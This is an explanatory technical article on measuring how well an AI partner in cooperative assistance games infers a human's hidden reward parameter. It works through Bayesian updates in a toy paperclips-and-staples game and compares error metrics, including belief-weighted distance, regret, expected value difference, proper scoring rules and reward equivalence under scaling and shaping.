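# Value alignment error: measuring how well an AI partner infers a human's hidden reward in cooperative tasks

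## How does an AI partner infer a reward it cannot see?

Value alignment error, a measure used in research on cooperation between humans and AI systems, is the distance between what an AI system has inferred a human wants and what the human actually wants. Researchers compute it mostly in simulated tasks. A program that stands in for the human is given a goal and acts on it, while an AI partner watches, infers the goal and tries to help. The name is not standard. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a "difference between the true and estimated values". The size of the error depends on how the partner forms its estimate. Explaining that requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards.

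### Rewards, and working backwards from behaviour

A reward function gives a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and higher is better. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation, or gives each action a probability. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest value.

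Much of the research uses rewards of a simple shape, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Each feature φ measures something about the situation, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. If the features are common knowledge, the AI only has to learn the weights, which make up the reward parameter, θ. This parameter can be a single number, a long list, or something richer. In the Minecraft building game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), θ is the complete block-by-block plan of a house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas most earlier studies used about ten or fewer possibilities for θ.

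Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in which researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the result to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres. But a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, which Ng and Russell already treated as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, since it makes all behaviour equally good.

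One response is to pick a single reward function by some rule of thumb. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidates instead and gave each a probability. Those probabilities are the partner's belief. (The word means no more than that here: a list of candidates with a number beside each.)

### The assistance game

Inferring a person's reward function does not determine what a robot should do with it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a person whose morning behaviour shows a desire for coffee. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can detect that desire, but a robot that adopted it would get coffee for itself, which would not help the person. They instead made the human's reward the robot's permanent objective, which the robot gets better at serving as it learns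 what that reward is.

They modeled this as a two-player game and named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Much of the later work uses the term "assistance game".

1. Chance draws a starting situation and a true reward parameter, θ*, from a distribution that both players know.
2. The human sees θ*. The partner does not.
3. At each step both players see the current situation and choose an action.
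4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ*. Each sees what the other did, and the world moves on.

In the 2016 definition, the partner receives the reward in the sense that it counts towards the partner's score, but the partner never observes it. The partner's policy takes in only past situations and actions. Li and colleagues state that both the reward function and the reward signals are invisible to the robot. Observing rewards could make inference much easier, because if a reward depends on one unknown number, a single observed reward may be enough to solve for it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the assistant does observe the reward that each pair of actions earned, though the human's preference may change from round to round.

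In an assistance game, the AI partner receives the same reward as the human, so it has no competing desires, and whatever goes wrong between the two comes from one side lacking information. This differs from the problem economists have long studied, in which an employer must design incentives for an employee with desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the partner a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, without the designer writing either in as a goal. The human may therefore choose some actions partly to inform the partner, and this teaching behaviour can differ from simply doing the task well.

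They also proved that if the two players can agree on a plan before the human sees θ*, some best possible plan depends only on the current situation and the partner's belief. The belief is therefore a natural thing to measure, since it holds everything in the partner's history that bears on what to do next.

### The office-supplies game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate all this with a game small enough to work by hand. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The reward parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and says how much paperclips count relative to staples:

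reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

The human moves first and makes two items, choosing (2,0), (1,1) or (0,2), where the first number counts paperclips. The partner sees this choice, then acts once on its own. It can make (90,0), (50,50) or (0,90), and then the game ends.

For the partner, those three options are worth 90θ, 50 and 90(1 − θ). All paperclips is best when θ is above 5/9, all staples is best when θ is below 4/9, and the even split is best in between. The human's own two items are worth at most 2, while the partner's can be worth as much as 90, so nearly all the reward depends on how the partner interprets the human's move.

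### The noisily rational human

To interpret that move, the partner needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given θ acts. Assuming that the person always takes the best action leaves no room for mistakes. If the partner assumes this and sees (2,0), it must assign zero probability to every θ below 0.5, and no later evidence can change that, even if the human chose (2,0) by mistake.

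Most work therefore assumes a person who usually chooses well and sometimes doesn't. In the version that Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, brought into assistance games, the human picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the human chooses at random, and as β grows, the choices concentrate on the best action. β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

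The definition of "value" is also a modelling choice. In the simplest model, the human evaluates each action as if working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this human "solipsistic" and note that it is the expert demonstrator of classical IRL. In Fisac and colleagues' model, the human also considers how an action will change the partner's belief.

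The exponential form comes from the Luce choice rule, a model of decisions from psychology and econometrics. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a separate justification. If we know only that a person's choices earn a satisfactory reward on average, the distribution that assumes the least beyond that is the one with the greatest entropy (roughly, the most spread-out one), which is exponential. The closer the person comes to the best achievable reward, the higher β is. This is a good argument for using the exponential form as a default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

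Even so, the default remains widely used. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats it as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a system learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of model outputs.

### One update, worked through

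With a human model in hand, the partner revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(observed action | θ) × old belief in θ

In this version of the office-supplies game, θ has three candidate values, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which are equally likely at first, and β = 1. This example adds the three candidates and β for illustration; in the 2016 paper, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The human chooses based on the value of their own two items and makes (2,0).

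If θ is 0.9, the human's options (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2) are worth 1.8, 1 and 0.2. Their exponentials are about 6.05, 2.72 and 1.22, which add up to 9.99, so the human makes (2,0) with probability 6.05 / 9.99, or about 0.61. The other two rows work the same way.

| Candidate θ | Value of (2,0) | Value of (1,1) | Value of (0,2) | Probability of (2,0) | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
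| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Because the candidates started out equally likely, the last column is the probabilities of (2,0) divided by their sum, 1.06. The partner now leans towards a human who likes paperclips, but not strongly. Had the human made (1,1), the partner would have learned very little, and its belief would have moved only to about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31.

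A larger β makes the same action more informative, up to a point. With β = 5, the belief after (2,0) becomes roughly 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and it stays there as β rises further. A human with θ = 0.5 is indifferent between the three options, so they choose (2,0) a third of the time however rational they are. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove the general result, which they call an inference ceiling. When the partner assumes that the human acts as if alone, an action that is best under two candidates cannot make the partner certain of either one.

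### Acting on the mean

The partner must now make something without knowing which of the three candidates is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that a partner acting alone from this point on should behave as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief.

In the example, the mean is 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.31 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.9, or about 0.68. At that θ, (90,0) is worth about 61, (50,50) is worth 50, and (0,90) is worth about 29, so the partner makes 90 paperclips. This is the right choice if θ* is 0.9, earning 81, but it earns only 9 if θ* is 0.1, when 90 staples would have earned 81.

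The theorem extends a result by Ramachandran and Amir, whose proof is short. A fixed policy leads to the same situations with the same probabilities whatever the reward function is, so its value is a weighted sum of the rewards in those situations. Averaging this sum over many reward functions gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of the average rewards. A policy's expected value under the belief therefore equals its value under the mean reward function, so the same policy maximizes both. When the reward is linear in θ, as it is here, the mean reward function is the reward function at the mean θ.

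Acting on the mean can earn more on average than acting on the most likely candidate. Suppose the partner's belief is 0.45 on θ = 0.1 and 0.55 on θ = 0.9. If it acts on the most likely candidate, it makes 90 paperclips, which earn either 9 or 81, and 48.6 on average. If it acts on the mean, 0.54, it chooses the even split, which earns 50 whichever candidate is true. The partner therefore does best by acting as if θ were 0.54, even though it knows that value is false.

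Whether the partner is acting alone also matters. While the human is still acting, the partner's actions can change what it later learns, and the best choice may be one that keeps options open. Fisac and colleagues' partner therefore accounts for its own future beliefs when it plans.

### Who knows the true reward

In a simulation, the researcher also knows θ* and can compare it with the partner's estimate, θ̂. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on a grid, using 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. A simulated human first steered a robot along a path, and the partner formed θ̂ from that path alone. The partner then took over from a random position. Li and colleagues make a similar comparison when they record how much probability the partner assigns to the human's true preference as the interaction goes on.

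The partner receives none of this information, and outside a simulation nobody has it. Arora and Doshi note that one measure needs the true reward function, which limits it to "formative evaluations", the kind developers run while still building a method. In the office-supplies game, the partner finishes with a belief of 0.57 in θ = 0.9. It cannot check whether that is the right candidate, but the evaluator can, having set θ* before the game began.

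## What is value alignment error, and how is it calculated?

To check a partner's inference, the evaluator has to combine the partner's belief and the true reward parameter into a single number. Researchers use several formulas for this, and different formulas can give different rankings of which of two partners has understood the human better.

No paper seems to define "value alignment error" under that name. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use "reward inference error" for nearly the same thing. Other papers use similar terms for different things. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) measures value alignment by the average reward an agent earns and the number of non-optimal actions it takes, which reflect performance rather than inference. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020)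 treats alignment as a property of a policy, which can be aligned with the human's reward function exactly or up to a tolerance ε. The "error alignment" that Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) propose in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* is even less related, since it measures how similar an AI system's mistakes are to a human's.

### Distance from a single estimate

The simplest version takes one estimate from the partner and measures how far it is from the truth:

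error = |θ̂ − θ*|

When θ is a list of numbers, the usual choice is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each entry.

Suppose θ* is 0.9 in the office-supplies game, so the human strongly prefers paperclips. The partner starts by assigning equal probability to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives a mean of 0.5 and an error of 0.40. After the human makes two paperclips, the mean rises to 0.68 and the error falls to 0.22.

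But a partner that holds a belief has no single estimate until someone picks a rule for extracting one. Li and colleagues' partner ends by adopting the most probable candidate. In the office-supplies game, that candidate is already the correct one, 0.9, after one action, so the error would be 0, even though the partner still gives the two wrong candidates a combined probability of 0.43. Using the mean can also mislead. If θ* were 0.5, the partner's error would be 0 before the human acted, just because the true value is in the middle of the range.

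Evaluators can also compare the reward functions themselves, outcome by outcome. Arora and Doshi write this as ‖R − R̂‖ₚ, where p sets how the individual differences combine (p = 1 adds their absolute values, p = 2 gives the Euclidean distance). If the estimate of θ is 0.68 and the true value is 0.9, the partner undervalues 90 paperclips by about 20 and overvalues 90 staples by the same amount, but it values the even split correctly because that is worth 50 for any θ. The result therefore depends on which outcomes the evaluator includes, as well as on the estimate.

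### Distance weighted by belief

Instead of reducing the belief to one estimate, the evaluator can measure the distance of every candidate from the truth and average the distances, giving each candidate as much weight as the partner does:

error = Σ b(θ) |θ − θ*|

Here b(θ) is the probability the partner assigns to θ. If θ can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum. In practice, evaluators can average over samples from the belief.

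Before the human acts, the three distances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 have equal weight, and their average is 0.40. After the human makes (2,0), the calculation is

0.12 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.4 + 0.57 × 0 ≈ 0.22

The weighted distance matches the error of the mean here only because θ* is the highest candidate, so every wrong candidate is too low. If θ* were 0.5, the candidates on either side would cancel out in the mean, and its error would start at zero even though the partner does not yet know θ*. The weighted distance would start at 0.27 because it doesn't let those candidates cancel out.

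Li and colleagues use this measure in GridWorld, a task in which two agents move around a grid and the human likes or dislikes certain points on it. They describe the measure as the Euclidean distance between θ and the true parameter, weighted by the belief, so the distance is apparently not squared. Their formula uses θ̂ for the true parameter, which differs from the notation used here.

Squaring the distance would give larger errors more weight relative to smaller ones. Each point in GridWorld is worth +1 or −1 to the human. Suppose θ lists these values, one per point. A candidate with one wrong entry is then at a distance of 2 from the truth, and a candidate with four wrong entries is at a distance of 4, so the second counts twice as much as the first. The squared distances are 4 and 16, so the second would count four times as much.

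Li and colleagues also report another "difference" that is easy to confuse with this one. It is the distance between the partner's belief and what the human thinks the partner believes. This distance can be zero even when the partner is wrong about the human's preferences, if the human knows what the partner has got wrong.

### Belief in the true parameter

Distance is less suited to cases where θ is a label rather than a quantity. In ChefWorld, the other task that Li and colleagues use, θ is the dish the human wants to cook, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between soup and salad. For this task, they record b(θ*), the probability that the partner gives to the true preference. Higher is better, so the corresponding error is 1 − b(θ*).

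In the office-supplies game this probability rises from 0.33 to 0.57. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) uses the same kind of quantity to compare two inference methods: the probability each assigns to a reward function, based on how a person moves through a grid. One method infers only the reward, and the other also infers how the person understands the grid.

The measure is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the rest of the probability is distributed. A partner that gives 0.57 to the truth gets the same result whether the remaining 0.43 is on a similar preference or the opposite one. The starting value also depends on the number of candidates. It is 0.33 with three equally likely candidates and 0.10 with ten, so a result of 0.4 would be a small improvement with three and a large one with ten. If θ can be any number between 0 and 1, a continuous belief distribution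 gives zero probability to any exact value, so the evaluator has to use the probability density at θ* or the probability within some range of it.

### Counting the lost reward

The measures so far compare reward parameters. A related group of measures compares what happens when the partner acts on its estimate.

Arora and Doshi conclude that the evaluator should compare the values of the learned policy and the true one, after ruling out two alternatives. They reject comparing reward functions directly, partly because rescaling a reward function can change all its numbers without changing the best policy. Two reward functions that differ in only a few places can also lead to very different behaviour. Comparing the policies' actions, for example by counting how often they match, can hide a serious error, because a single wrong action can ruin a task while barely changing the count.

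Write V(π, θ*) for the value of a policy π, counted with the true reward. The regret is then

regret = V(best policy for θ*, θ*) − V(policy for θ̂, θ*)

Value alignment error is never negative, because no policy can have a higher value than the best one. Both policies are evaluated using the true reward, so the partner's estimate of the reward only affects which policy it follows.

In the office-supplies game with θ* = 0.9, the best choice is 90 paperclips, worth 81. Before the human acts, the partner's mean estimate of θ is 0.5, so it would choose the even split, worth 50, for a regret of 31. After seeing the human choose (2,0), the partner makes 90 paperclips and its regret is 0. That one action removes all the regret but only about half of the belief-weighted distance.

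Papers on inverse reinforcement learning usually call this quantity the expected value difference (EVD). Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, describe it as a measure of regret and average the loss over the task's possible starting situations. It has the same units as the task's reward, so a regret of 31 can't be interpreted without knowing the range of possible rewards. They also propose an extended version of the measure, which they suggest dividing by the difference in value between the best and worst policies. In the office-supplies game, the worst choice is 90 staples, worth 9, so the difference is 72 and the initial regret of 31 becomes 0.43.

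Inverse learning error (ILE) uses the same two policies but compares their values from every situation, including those in which the task never begins:

ILE = ‖V(best policy for θ*) − V(policy for θ̂)‖ₚ

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the measure to Choi and Kim (2011) and use p = 1, which adds up the losses. Suppose a task always starts in the same situation, and a learned policy does perfectly from there but would lose 5 from each of 20 situations that never come up. Its expected value difference is 0 and its inverse learning error is 100. The larger figure could matter if the partner later works somewhere else. But the sum also grows with the size of the task. The paper's three test problems have 500, 16 and 10 situations, so their inverse learning errors can't be compared directly.

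Value alignment error also depends on which policy is evaluated. In the office-supplies game, the partner acts on the mean of its belief. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) instead draw a candidate at random from the belief and evaluate the best policy for that candidate. A partner that acted on such a draw would lose 72 if it drew 0.1, 31 if it drew 0.5 and nothing if it drew 0.9. Its average loss would be 34.3 before the human's action and 18.0 afterwards, compared with 0 afterwards for a partner that acts on the mean.

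A lower expected value difference doesn't always mean that the belief is more concentrated at the true parameter, though Mandyam and colleagues interpret it that way. Any θ above 5/9 makes paperclips the best choice, so a partner that split its belief between 0.6 and 0.7 would have an expected value difference of 0 while giving no probability to the true value, 0.9. Mandyam and colleagues still have a good reason to use the measure, because different methods may learn reward functions of different forms, and comparing policies avoids having to match them up.

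*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) separates a method's estimate of the reward from the policy it produces. The paper's EVD uses the best policy for the learned reward, while its stochastic EVD uses the policy the method outputs, which may be partly random. Suppose a partner has learned that paperclips are best but makes them only 90% of the time and picks each of the other options 5% of the time. The partner's EVD is 0 and its stochastic EVD is about 5. EVD is the better measure of inference, because this loss comes from how the partner acts and not from what it has inferred.

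### Two partners, ranked differently

The formulas can also disagree about which partner is better. Let θ* be 0.9 again, and take two partners with different beliefs:

- Partner A gives 0.5 to θ = 0.5 and 0.5 to θ = 0.9.
- Partner B gives 0.2 to θ = 0.1 and 0.8 to θ = 0.9.

| Measure | Partner A | Partner B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-weighted distance | 0.20 | 0.16 | B |
| Belief-weighted squared distance | 0.08 | 0.128 | A |
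| Belief in the true parameter | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Regret, acting on the mean | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| EVD, acting on a random draw | 15.5 | 14.4 | B |

Partner B is more likely to be right, but its error is large when it is wrong. Squaring gives that large error more weight, enough that A scores better. Both partners have the same regret because their means, 0.70 and 0.74, lead to 90 paperclips.

These rankings are all valid, but each is based on a slightly different measure. If a paper reports an "error" without giving its formula, readers can't tell which measure it used. The detail most easily left out is whether the distances were squared, which in this case determines what ranks first.

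The squared version has one advantage, which is that it splits exactly into two parts. Let m be the mean of the partner's belief. Then

Σ b(θ)(θ − θ*)² = (m − θ*)² + Σ b(θ)(θ − m)²

The equation follows from writing θ − θ* as (θ − m) + (m − θ*), squaring it, and averaging over the belief. The cross term averages to zero because the candidates' deviations from their mean cancel out. This leaves the first term on the right, which is the squared error of the mean, and the second, which is the variance of the belief and measures how spread out it is. When θ is a list, the same split holds with the variances of the entries added together.

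Partner A's total error of 0.08 consists of 0.04 from the mean and 0.04 from the spread. Partner B's total of 0.128 consists of about 0.026 from the mean and 0.102 from the spread. B's mean contributes less error than A's, and its total is higher only because its belief is more spread out.

The distinction helps with diagnosis because two partners can have the same combined score for different reasons. One with a large error in the mean and little spread is confident in the wrong answer, while one with a small error in the mean and a lot of spread is uncertain and may only need more evidence.

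### Why an honest belief can score worse

A spread-out belief isn't necessarily a fault, because the partner should be uncertain when the evidence is ambiguous. The belief-weighted distances favour a partner that is more certain than the evidence justifies, which a good measure shouldn't do.

Suppose that the human's behaviour has left two candidates, and that among all the cases that look like this one, θ* is 0.9 in 60% and 0.1 in 40%. An honest partner gives 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.1. When the truth is 0.9, its belief-weighted distance is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and when the truth is 0.1, it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. On average, this comes to

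0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384

An overconfident partner that has seen the same evidence as the honest partner puts all its belief on 0.9. Its distance is 0 in 60% of cases and 0.8 in the rest, so its average error is 0.32, which is lower than the honest partner's.

This happens because the score is an average weighted by the partner's own probabilities. Given the evidence, the expected distance from the truth is 0.32 for the candidate 0.9 and 0.48 for the candidate 0.1. Any mix of the two has an expected score between those values, so the lowest expected score always comes from putting all the probability on the candidate with the smallest expected distance. The same reasoning applies to the squared distance, to belief in the true parameter, and to the expected value difference of a random draw.

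The squared distance can even give a lower error to certainty in a value that the evidence has ruled out than to an honest belief. Suppose the evidence has ruled out 0.5 and left 0.1 and 0.9 equally likely. An honest belief, which puts half its probability on each remaining value, has an average squared distance of 0.32. Certainty in 0.5 has an average of 0.16.

Overconfidence can also reduce reward. In the earlier example, where the partner's belief put 0.55 on 0.9 and 0.45 on 0.1, acting on the mean earned more on average than acting on 0.9 alone. But certainty in 0.9 has a lower average belief-weighted distance, 0.36 compared with 0.396 for the 0.55/0.45 belief, so an evaluator who went by the distance would pick the partner that earns less. The loss could be greater in a longer task, because no later evidence can bring back a candidate that the partner has ruled out.

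### Proper scoring rules

Forecasters face the same problem. A weather service that thinks the chance of rain is 60% shouldn't be able to improve its record by announcing 100%. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) calls a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

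To apply this to a partner, treat its belief as the forecast and θ* as the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery count higher scores as better. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for a software package, gives the definition with lower scores as better, which suits an error. If p is the distribution that θ* really comes from and q is any other belief, then a proper score S satisfies

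E[S(p, θ*)] ≤ E[S(q, θ*)]

The simplest strictly proper rule for this purpose is the log score:

log score = −log b(θ*)

Like the ChefWorld measure, the logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the true reward, but the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, 2.30 if it is 0.1, and infinite if it is 0. In the office-supplies game, the score falls from 1.10 to 0.56 after the human's action.

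The energy score keeps the idea of distance. It starts from the belief-weighted distance and subtracts a correction for spread:

energy score = E|X − θ*| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the partner's belief. The first term is the belief-weighted distance, and the correction is half the average distance between the two draws. In the office-supplies game, the score is 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22 before the human acts and 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.08 afterwards. When θ is a single number, the score is called the continuous ranked probability score. Gneiting notes in a set of slides that it has the same units as the forecast quantity and becomes the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. An evaluator can therefore use it to compare a partner that holds a belief with one that gives only a single estimate.

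Returning to the 60/40 case, the average scores are as follows.

| Measure | Honest belief | Certain of 0.9 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-weighted distance | 0.384 | 0.32 | Certain |
| Belief-weighted squared distance | 0.307 | 0.256 | Certain |
| Belief in the true parameter | 0.52 | 0.60 | Certain |
| EVD, acting on a random draw | 34.6 | 28.8 | Certain |
| Regret, acting on the mean | 28.8 | 28.8 | Tie |
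| Log score | 0.67 | Infinite | Honest |
| Energy score | 0.192 | 0.32 | Honest |

The tie in regret occurs because many beliefs lead to the same action, and so to the same regret. Regret is still proper as long as the partner acts optimally on what it believes, because an honest belief then leads it to the action with the highest expected reward, and no other belief can give it a lower expected regret. It isn't strictly proper, because other beliefs can give the same expected regret.

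The squared distance is biased because it counts the same uncertainty twice. It is the sum of the squared error of the belief's mean and the belief's variance. For an honest belief, the expected squared error of the mean already equals the variance, 0.154 in this case, so the expected total is 0.307. Subtracting the variance leaves the squared error of the mean, which is proper but not strictly proper, because beliefs with the same mean get the same score.

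The choice of strictly proper score depends on what θ is. The log score suits labels such as dishes because it needs no notion of distance. However, a single probability of zero on the true value makes the average infinite, and the score treats all wrong candidates alike. If the true value is 0.9 and a partner gives it a probability of 0.6, the log score is 0.51 whether the remaining probability is on 0.5 or on 0.1. The energy score accounts for distance, so it is 0.064 in the first case and 0.128 in the second. It is also easy to estimate from samples, which helps when there are too many candidates to list. Proper scores are also regularly used outside machine learning. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score, and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, a proper rule based on squared differences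 between probabilities and outcomes.

Partner B does better than partner A under both strictly proper scores, with a log score of 0.22 against 0.69 and an energy score of 0.03 against 0.10. But this doesn't show that B's belief is better justified, because the scores come from a single true parameter. If θ* is always 0.9, a partner that is certain of 0.9 gets a perfect score under every rule, including the proper ones, even if it ignores the human completely. Proper scores are guaranteed to favour the justified belief on average when the evaluator draws θ* many times from the same distribution that the partner starts with as its belief. An experiment that tests the same preference every time doesn't meet that condition, whichever score it uses.

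## When do two different rewards count as the same?

A score based on distance depends on which distance the evaluator picks, and Euclidean distance, the obvious choice, can mislead. Suppose a human's true weights for paperclips and staples are (1, 2), and two partners estimate them as (2, 4) and (2, 1). The Euclidean distance from the true weights is 2.24 for (2, 4) and only 1.41 for (2, 1). But a human with weights (2, 4) has the same preferences as one with weights (1, 2), while a human with weights (2, 1) prefers paperclips to staples, which reverses the true preference.

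Dividing each pair of weights by its length fixes this problem. Both (1, 2) and (2, 4) become (0.45, 0.89), while (2, 1) becomes (0.89, 0.45), so the distances from the true weights are now 0 and 0.63.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies the same way, because multiplying a reward by a large number doesn't change its ranking. A very small reward and its negative can be arbitrarily close together, yet they rank every pair of policies in opposite ways.

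Even 0.63 may understate the error, since two lists of unit length can be up to 2 apart. If the human must always make exactly one item, only the difference between the weights matters. Subtracting the average leaves (−0.5, 0.5) for the true weights and (0.5, −0.5) for the estimate (2, 1). These are exact opposites, so after scaling they are 2 apart. If the human can also make nothing, subtracting the average is no longer valid, because a positive weight then means that making the item is better than making nothing.

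### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. Neither does adding a constant c to the reward at every step of a task that never ends. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, every policy gains the same c/(1 − γ). The constant does matter when the partner can end the task. If cooking stops once the dish is on the table, an extra +1 per step gives the partner a reason to cook slowly.

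The less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, take from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The partner gains the potential of the situation it enters and pays the potential of the one it leaves. Along any path these amounts cancel, because the γΦ(s′) gained on entering a situation equals the discounted charge for leaving it one step later. Only −Φ(starting situation) remains, and that is the same for every policy. (Adding a constant to every step is the special case in which all situations have the same potential.)

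For example, a robot can stand in the hall or the kitchen and chooses at each step whether to cross. The human wants it in the kitchen, and γ is 0.5. The shaped reward below uses a potential of 0 for the hall and 10 for the kitchen.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Opposite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 | 1 |
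| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | −4 | 0 |

Under the shaped reward, the robot loses 4 for every step it stays in the kitchen, where the human wants it, but leaving is still worse. Staying forever is worth −8 and leaving for good is worth −10. This gap of 2 is exactly the gap under the true reward. Yet the Euclidean distance from the true reward is 12.2 for the shaped reward and only 2 for the opposite one.

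A reward parameter can also be the weight on a shaping term. If a feature measures progress towards a goal in the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), its weight doesn't affect which policy is best. Two partners could therefore report different errors only because they estimate that weight differently.

Skalse and colleagues add another harmless change, S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. For example, if stirring produces a good sauce half the time, a reward of 10 for a good sauce and 0 for a bad one is worth the same, on average, as a reward of 5 for either. S′-redistribution also includes any change to the reward for a move that can never happen. They cite a theorem by Skalse and Abate showing that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling,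 shaping and S′-redistribution.

Ranking all policies identically is a stricter condition than agreeing on the best one. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and then it chooses the user's least favourite option. The same problem can arise in the office-supplies game. A partner that infers θ = 0.6 when the true value is 0.9 still makes 90 paperclips, which is the best choice. But if a new machine raised the even split from (50, 50) to (60, 60), the partner would switch to the even split, which is worth 60, when the paperclips are worth 81. This error produces no regret in the original game, but a distance between the rewards can detect it.

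### Telling a strong preference from a steady hand

Different rewards can produce the same behaviour. With a noisily rational human, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so when the reward is linear in θ, behaviour depends only on the product of β and θ. For example, a human with weights (1, 2) and β = 2 picks a staple over a paperclip 88% of the time, and so does a human with weights (2, 4) and β = 1. The partner cannot tell these two humans apart by watching them. Often the partner cannot learn even the product. If β is so large that the human always picks the staple, the partner learns only that the staple weight is larger.

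Economists derived the exponential formula for such choices in a way that makes the ambiguity easier to see. In the models that Sanghvi and colleagues review, each action's value has a random "shock" added to it, which the observer never sees, and the person takes the action with the highest total. Averaging over shocks from a suitable fixed distribution gives the formula. The estimated reward is therefore measured relative to the size of the shocks. An estimate twice as large means that preferences are twice as strong relative to the noise, which could reflect stronger preferences or less noise.

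Value alignment error can therefore be nonzero even when the partner has the human's preferences exactly right. Suppose the simulated human has weights (1, 2) and β = 2, but the partner assumes β = 1. With enough data the partner converges on (2, 4), and the error is 2.24, although its only mistake is about how reliably the human acts on those preferences. A wrong human model can also distort the direction of an estimate, which is more serious, and a raw distance doesn't distinguish the two mistakes.

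Shaping doesn't change the action probabilities either. It lowers the long-run value of every action available in a situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), which cancels when the exponentials are normalized into probabilities.

### Fixing the scale in advance

Many experiments avoid the ambiguity through how they define θ. A fixed, finite list of candidates is enough if no two entries are equivalent. In Li and colleagues' GridWorld, every point is worth +1 or −1, so no candidate is a rescaled copy of another. The weights in the office-supplies game always add up to 1, which also rules out rescaled copies. But if a list contained both (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the partner also had to infer β, its starting assumptions about β would fix its relative belief in the two. Its belief in the true parameter could then remain low even if it understood the human well.

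A partner that knows the true β can learn the scale of the human's reward. With β = 1, a human with weights (1, 2) picks the staple 73% of the time and a human with weights (2, 4) picks it 88% of the time, so the partner can tell them apart by how often they pick something else. The raw distance is then meaningful, though it partly reflects how consistently the human chooses. In a simulation, this test is fair only if the partner has the same β as the program that plays the human.

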